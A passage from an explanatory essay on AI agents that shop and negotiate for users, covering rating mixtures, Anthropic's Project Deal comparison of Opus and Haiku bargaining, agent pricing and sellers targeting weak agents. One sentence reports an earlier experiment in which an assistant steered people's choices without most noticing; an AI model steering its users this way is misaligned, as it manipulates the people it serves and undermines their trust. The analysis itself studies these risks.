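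Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can come close to people's preferences. They had one model rate films using 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had about 71% less squared error, measured against average human ratings, than the best single set. A plain average did worse than the best single set. In small simulated markets, users always did at least as well as the formula guarantees, and in most cases they gained significantly from having two advisers instead of one.

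The weakest assumption behind this protection is that users can tell which agent serves them best. In the Kindle experiment described earlier, most people didn't notice that an assistant was steering them. If users can't recognise a loyal agent, making one won't win a maker more customers, and the argument fails. Independent tests could help, but only if users followed the results and makers didn't change their agents afterwards. Such changes can't happen in the model, where each provider is assumed to commit to its system's behaviour in advance.

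### Unequal agents

Users may also fail to notice when their agent is worse at its job. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then haggled with one another without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times, and employees exchanged the actual goods after only one of the runs. In that run, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know which model had represented them.

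For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given a median price of $12 and an average of about $20. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Users with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of making a sale.

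People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed the disadvantage. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with their colleagues, and both models are now out of date. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the price differences may partly reflect better opportunities instead of better bargaining. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* says that most online shops have fixed prices. A bargaining advantage matters more on sites such as eBay and Facebook Marketplace, and in wholesale trade. But a stronger agent can help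 at fixed prices too. In the fake-deal test, Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake.

Whether poorer users will be served worse depends partly on the price of better agents. Shahidi and colleagues give reasons to expect low prices. Copying software costs almost nothing, and beyond some point extra computing power improves agents less and less. But they also expect makers to offer limited free versions alongside full paid ones. Free agents may depend on advertising, which creates conflicts of interest.

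Even users who can afford the better agent may be right not to buy it. The $2.45 saving is about 12% of the average price in Project Deal. If that percentage held for everything a household buys by negotiation, the household would need to spend more than about $164 a month on such purchases to recover a $20 monthly subscription. A household that spent $80 would save about $10, so it would do better to keep the weaker agent and pay the higher prices.

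Poorer users could still be better off than they are now. Few people can hire a professional negotiator, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could give anyone the experience of a frequent trader. The danger is greater if sellers replace fixed prices with negotiation and use stronger agents than their customers do. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The two sets of deals involved different goods, so only part of that gap may be due to the buyer's model.

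Strong agents can protect the users of weak ones as long as sellers can't tell them apart. Suppose half of all buyers use agents that catch half of false claims, and the rest use agents that catch none. A seller that makes the same false claim to everyone faces a 25% chance of discovery, so a loss of $68 is enough to deter a lie that gains it $17. If the seller can recognise the weak agents, it can lie only to them, and no penalty will deter it because nobody catches it. Ning notes that sellers might offer different terms to different groups of buyers if they could identify the system each buyer used. Agents that sign their requests already reveal which company operates them. Users of cheap agents would be safer if neither the signature nor the agent's behaviour revealed whether they have the free or the paid version.
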